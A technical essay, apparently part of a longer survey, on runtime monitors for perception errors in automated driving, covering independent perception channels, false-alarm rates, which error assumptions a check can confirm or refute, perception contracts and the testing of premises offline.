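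Even an explanation that has no influence on the path can contain claims about perception. If the text mentions a vehicle directly ahead, radar can be used to check whether one is there. The explanation thus restores a small part of the object list, usually only the objects that seem relevant to the manoeuvre. A pedestrian the model has overlooked won't appear in the text, so the explanation and the path can match even while the car is driving towards the pedestrian.

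### Adding a separate perception channel

A separate detector or occupancy map gives the monitor a description of the scene that doesn't come from the driving model. This makes many of the earlier checks possible again, including bounds from agreement and searches for obstacles in raw lidar returns. The monitor can also compare the planned path with this description. If the description includes a stationary obstacle on the path, either the description or the plan is wrong.

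*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on three end-to-end models. A separate network, BEVFormer, builds a map of surrounding objects from several cameras. The monitor predicts how the objects and the car will move over the next three seconds and checks for overlaps. If it finds a danger in several recent frames, a rule-based driver takes control until the model's plans have been safe for 20 frames in a row.

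In simulated traffic with many hazards, the share of successful routes rose from 14–17% to 33–40%, depending on the model. The monitor intervened before about 94% of violations, and 64% of its interventions were necessary. With perfect data from the simulator in place of BEVFormer's output, these figures rose only to 97% and 69%, so most of the unnecessary interventions didn't come from BEVFormer's errors. Mistakes in predicting what other road users will do are a more likely cause.

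False alarms would matter more with a better driving model. If a model committed ten violations per kilometre, similar to the rates in this test, a monitor with the measured accuracy would make about 9.4 necessary and 5.3 unnecessary interventions per kilometre. If a much better model committed one violation per 1,000 kilometres, and ordinary traffic reduced unnecessary interventions to 1% of the rate above, the monitor would still make about 56 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

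Wang and colleagues describe freedom from detailed maps and extensive hand-written rules as an advantage of end-to-end models, but adding a separate channel gives up much of that advantage, because their monitor needs many rules and the lane-aware monitor needs a map. The monitor took 365 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 5.5 metres. Most of that time went into building BEVFormer's map, and with perfect data the monitor needed only about 4 milliseconds. Because BEVFormer uses cameras, glare or darkness could also make it miss the same pedestrian that the driving model misses. A lidar or radar channel would be more independent, but a developer who chose a camera-only design to save money would have to pay for the extra sensor.

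A monitor can make driving worse even if it never raises an alarm. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor meant to detect when a car drove in a different direction from its instructions. The monitor never detected a conflict, but it also limited the controls at all times. These limits cut short evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score when the monitor was combined with the paper's improved text input.

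The objection about cost is strongest against a complete second perception system. A channel that detects only solid obstacles on the planned path has a much simpler task, as in Perception Simplex, and the radar check by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues needs no additional neural network. The objection about false alarms is harder to answer, since their guard made the car slower even with this narrow test. A mild first response, such as releasing the accelerator, would make each false alarm less disruptive but leave less distance for braking if the obstacle was real.

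## Which assumptions about perception error the checks can confirm

A separate perception channel is worth adding only if agreement with it justifies an assumption that the safety argument couldn't otherwise use. Many different errors can pass the same check, so engineers need a criterion for what a pass confirms. Let *E* be the set of all errors that could occur under some stated premises, such as "the lidar is accurate to 10 centimetres", including the case of no error.

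- A pass confirms an assumption if every error in *E* that could have produced the pass satisfies the assumption.
- An alarm refutes an assumption if no error in *E* that satisfies the assumption could have triggered the alarm.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, defines knowledge similarly. An observer knows that a property holds only if it holds in every possible history of the system that fits the observations. In one example, a system gives the same signal forever whether or not a hidden error has occurred, so no observer can detect the error. In another, a visible signal always follows the error, but the delay has no upper limit. An observer will eventually detect that error, but it might be too late for a car to brake.

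The monitor in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives one of four verdicts: satisfied, violated, unknown or out-of-model. "Out-of-model" means that the observations contradict the assumptions. Assumptions can also let the monitor draw conclusions about events it can't observe. For example, if event *a* is always followed by ten time units without event *b*, a monitor that sees *a* at times 0 and 10 can conclude that *b* does not happen before time 20.

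### Two thresholds for one comparison

Suppose the safety argument assumes that the camera measures the distance to a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, and the check takes as a premise that the lidar is accurate to within 10 centimetres. The result of the check depends on how far apart the two measured distances are.

| Difference between the reports | Verdict on the camera | Reason |
|---|---|---|
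| Up to 40 cm | satisfied | the camera's error is at most 40 + 10 = 50 cm |
| 40 to 60 cm | unknown | the camera's error could be above or below 50 cm |
| More than 60 cm | violated | the camera's error is more than 60 − 10 = 50 cm |

A monitor with a single threshold of 50 centimetres would therefore sometimes pass without confirming any assumption and sometimes raise an alarm without refuting one. If engineers also assume that the camera is never wrong by more than 2 metres, a difference of 3 metres is out-of-model, because at least one assumption must be false.

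Refuting an assumption also depends on the software between the sensor and the monitor. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that an input library may change the data's format before a component receives it. The paper therefore adds a verification step before deployment to ensure that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations.

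### Seven common assumptions

Engineers could confirm any assumption by adopting it as a premise, so the table includes only premises that they could support with separate evidence.

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels differ by at most *d* | Confirmable | The monitor measures the difference directly, once it has matched the reports to the same object. |
| The position error is at most *ε* | Confirmable under a premise | One channel must have a known accuracy, or the possible faults must come from a list with known rates. Otherwise a shared error, or a fault that the estimate absorbs, can pass at any size. |
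| No missed objects in a region | Confirmable under a premise | Every object there must produce lidar returns that a geometric search is certain to find. |
| At most *k* consecutive misses | Only refutable from tracks | A longer gap in a track refutes it if the object stayed in view, but an object that the detector never finds has no track. The premise in the row above would make it confirmable for the drive so far. |
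| The class is correct | Only refutable | An impossible height or speed rules out a class, but a life-size poster can pass as a pedestrian. |
| Two channels fail independently | Neither | Every record of their agreements and disagreements fits independent errors with suitable rates. Four channels can sometimes refute independence but can't confirm it, because an error that all four share looks like the truth. |
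| Errors have a given rate or distribution | Neither | A single pass or alarm can occur at almost any error rate. Long records give an estimate only under further premises, such as independence. |

These verdicts apply to the current moment or the drive so far, but a safety argument usually needs its assumptions to hold on future drives too. Bollig gives an example in which a monitor checks that no error ever occurs. The monitor can eventually confirm this, but only because the system model includes a signal that rules out all later errors. A pedestrian detector has no such signal, so no number of successful drives can prove that it will never miss someone 14 times in a row.

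Locating a fault also requires a premise, because a diagnostic graph guarantees a correct answer only up to a limited number of simultaneous failures.

### How a pass or an alarm changes the probability

A check that fails the strict criterion can still provide evidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 frames contains a hazardous miss, and a check catches 90% of these misses but also raises an alarm on 1% of the other frames. In a million frames, the results would be:

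| | Alarm | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames with a hazardous miss | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 frames without one | 9,990 | 989,010 |

When the check passes, the probability of a hazardous miss is 100 out of 989,110, or about 1 in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, the probability is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve alarms are false, but 8% is still well above the 1% braking threshold derived earlier.

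Suppose the scene then continues for ten frames and the check passes every time. If the check's mistakes were independent from frame to frame, each pass would divide the odds of a miss by about ten, and after ten passes the probability of a miss would be about 1 in 9 trillion. But the 10% of misses the check overlooks may all involve objects it can never detect. In that case only the first pass lowers the probability, which stays near 1 in 10,000 however many passes follow.

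### How the safety argument fixes the limit

Engineers choose what to check by working backwards from an accident. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit a person. A monitor can enforce this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. On a road, stopping for every detected object would be too cautious, and a laser alone can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. The safety argument therefore has to include limits on the errors of the network that distinguishes them.

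The limit in the stopped-car scenario comes from a case study by Salay and colleagues. Their simulated car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour. In the worst case, the vehicle drops off the car's list when it is 19.65 metres away, and the car accelerates instead of braking. After 0.48 seconds, the car can no longer avoid a crash. At ten frames a second, that is five frames. The tracker covers the first nine misses before that, which brings the total to fourteen missed frames. This limit depends on the speed, the brakes, the frame rate and the tracker, so changing any of them could change what the monitor has to check.

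Salay and colleagues then estimate how often fourteen misses would occur during one approach, which lasts up to 55 frames. They assume the misses are independent and use cautious miss rates of 6.7% per frame in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. The estimated rate is about 1 in 10,000 approaches, some 700 times lower than the average miss rate for a single frame. They acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars. If the detector could never recognise 1 in 1,000 stopped cars, the true rate would be at least ten times their estimate.

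*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same argument to a camera-based detector and adds a monitor based on fuzzy rules. The monitor uses the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and measures of image quality such as contrast and blur, but not the detected objects. During training, it sorts images into groups with similar conditions and learns whether the detector is reliable in each. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong partly to a group. The monitor found ten groups and classified the detector as unreliable in two, one of which contains dark city streets on clear nights. The safety argument excludes the conditions in these two groups.

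In its final calculation, the study treats every missed stopped car as a crash, even if the miss lasts only one frame. This avoids assuming independence, but gives a crash probability of up to 5.1 in 10,000 per frame, which would allow about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames a second. The study leaves a safety expert to decide whether this result is acceptable. A limit based on fourteen misses could give a much lower figure, but it would require evidence of how long misses last, which rates from individual images don't provide.

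The study also evaluated the monitor with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Safety gain is the benefit from the monitor's alarms, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss from needless alarms. About 0.5% of the test images contained a hazardous miss. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these misses, so its safety gain for them was zero, and it raised false alarms on 3.2% of the images. A monitor based on a neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

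The study attributes the low gain to having already excluded the worst conditions. The test set also contained only about 11 hazardous misses, so catching none is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 24%. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the published figures the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. Still, on this evidence, a pass from the fuzzy monitor gives no reason to think a hazardous miss is less likely.

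### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a more formal way to connect perception errors to safety. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function *M* that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state *x*. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the perception system's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
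- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe even if its estimates are the worst ones that *M*(*x*) permits.

The vehicle is safe if both conformance and correctness hold. Larger sets make conformance easier but correctness harder. The algorithm therefore narrows the range of environments, such as the amount of fog, until it finds a safe contract or an environment in which the vehicle fails.

Engineers can prove correctness mathematically from a model of the vehicle, but they have to test conformance on labelled data. If a share *p̂* of *n* independent samples conforms, then with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* the true share *p* satisfies

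*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

For a simulated drone flying through gates, Li and colleagues aimed for 70% conformance to the perception contract with 99% confidence, which required 5,756 samples. All 20 test flights in environments the algorithm accepted stayed within the safe corridor, while 19 of 20 flights in other environments left it. The contract separated safe environments from unsafe ones well, but the safety proof requires 100% conformance. The sample-size formula also assumes samples not used to build the contract, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

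A monitor can't check conformance during operation because *M*(*x*) depends on the true state. Li and colleagues propose using the preimage instead, which is the set of all true states that the contract permits for a given estimate *y*:

*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

Suppose the contract is that estimated distances are within 10% of the truth. An estimate of 22 metres then means the obstacle is between 20 and 24.4 metres away. If the car needs 21 metres to stop, it should brake as if the obstacle were 20 metres away.

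*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies this idea in the driving simulations described at the start. A neural network learns the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. The extra caution added only 2.8% to the average driving time in the runs it made safe. But on test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, and the car cannot detect when the set is wrong. If no state in the set is dangerous, the car is safe provided the premise of conformance holds, but this check does not test that premise.

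### Confirming safety without confirming accuracy

In some cases a monitor can confirm that a vehicle is safe without assuming anything about perception. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, study an aircraft that uses a camera network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. They leave the network out of their model, let its estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and calculate which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe.

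One version of the result refers to both true and estimated positions, so developers can use it only with labelled data. It can accept estimates that a test of accuracy would reject. For example, if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and turned further right, three of the nine possible combinations of estimated position and heading are acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left.

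A second version refers only to the estimates, so a monitor can check it during taxiing. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. As long as every estimate makes the controller steer straight, the aircraft stays on the line, even if all the estimates are wrong. Passing the check therefore confirms that the aircraft is safe, but not that the estimates are accurate. This conclusion depends on a known starting position and a correct model of the controller and the aircraft's movement.

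The monitor has to reject any sequence that could be unsafe for some true position, so it also rejects many harmless ones. The researchers estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and found that the probability of an alarm approaches 100% as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The method would also be hard to apply in traffic, where engineers have no complete model of how other road users will move.

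### Premises that engineers can test offline

Almost every confirmation in this section depends on a premise that the monitor can't confirm. A critic could call the checks worthless because they replace one unproven assumption with another. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, accept that a safety guarantee no longer holds if its assumptions fail.

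The reply is that engineers can choose premises that are easier to test before deployment. If a pass and a true premise together imply the assumption, then a violation can pass only when the premise is false. Therefore

P(pass and assumption violated) ≤ P(premise violated)

Suppose tests show that the lidar is wrong by more than 10 centimetres in at most 1 in 10,000 frames. If the check flags every frame in which the camera and lidar differ by more than 40 centimetres, a camera error above 50 centimetres can pass in at most 1 in 10,000 frames, however strongly the two sensors' errors are correlated. Engineers can measure the lidar's accuracy against surveyed targets, and the result still applies after the camera network is retrained. Without the check, engineers would have to measure the camera's error rate again after every update.

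This reply is limited because the bound can't be lower than the lidar's own failure rate. Claiming that both channels fail together much more rarely than either one alone requires an assumption about how correlated their failures are. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise say that the benefit of redundancy depends on errors being independent or weakly correlated. The objection largely succeeds against that assumption, because showing that the correlation is at most 1 in 10,000 would take hundreds of millions of hours, as calculated earlier.

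Ruchkin and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that each premise holds during operation, then combining the estimates. Two premises that hold with probabilities of 95% and 90% have an 85.5% chance of both holding if they are independent, and between 85% and 90% however they are related. Independence matters much more for the probability that both fail, which is 0.5% if they are independent but could be as high as 5%. In tests on a simple car-control problem and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimates predicted safety violations better than the individual ones did.

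These estimates have to be calibrated, so that premises rated at 90% hold in 90% of cases. Developers can check calibration only where they know the true state. Li and colleagues also warn that their guarantee makes sense only if operating conditions match those in the samples. A lidar test on clean sensors in summer, for example, is weak evidence about dirty sensors in snow. A monitor can detect some changes in conditions, such as in the weather or the number of lidar returns, and the car can then stop relying on premises tested only in other conditions.
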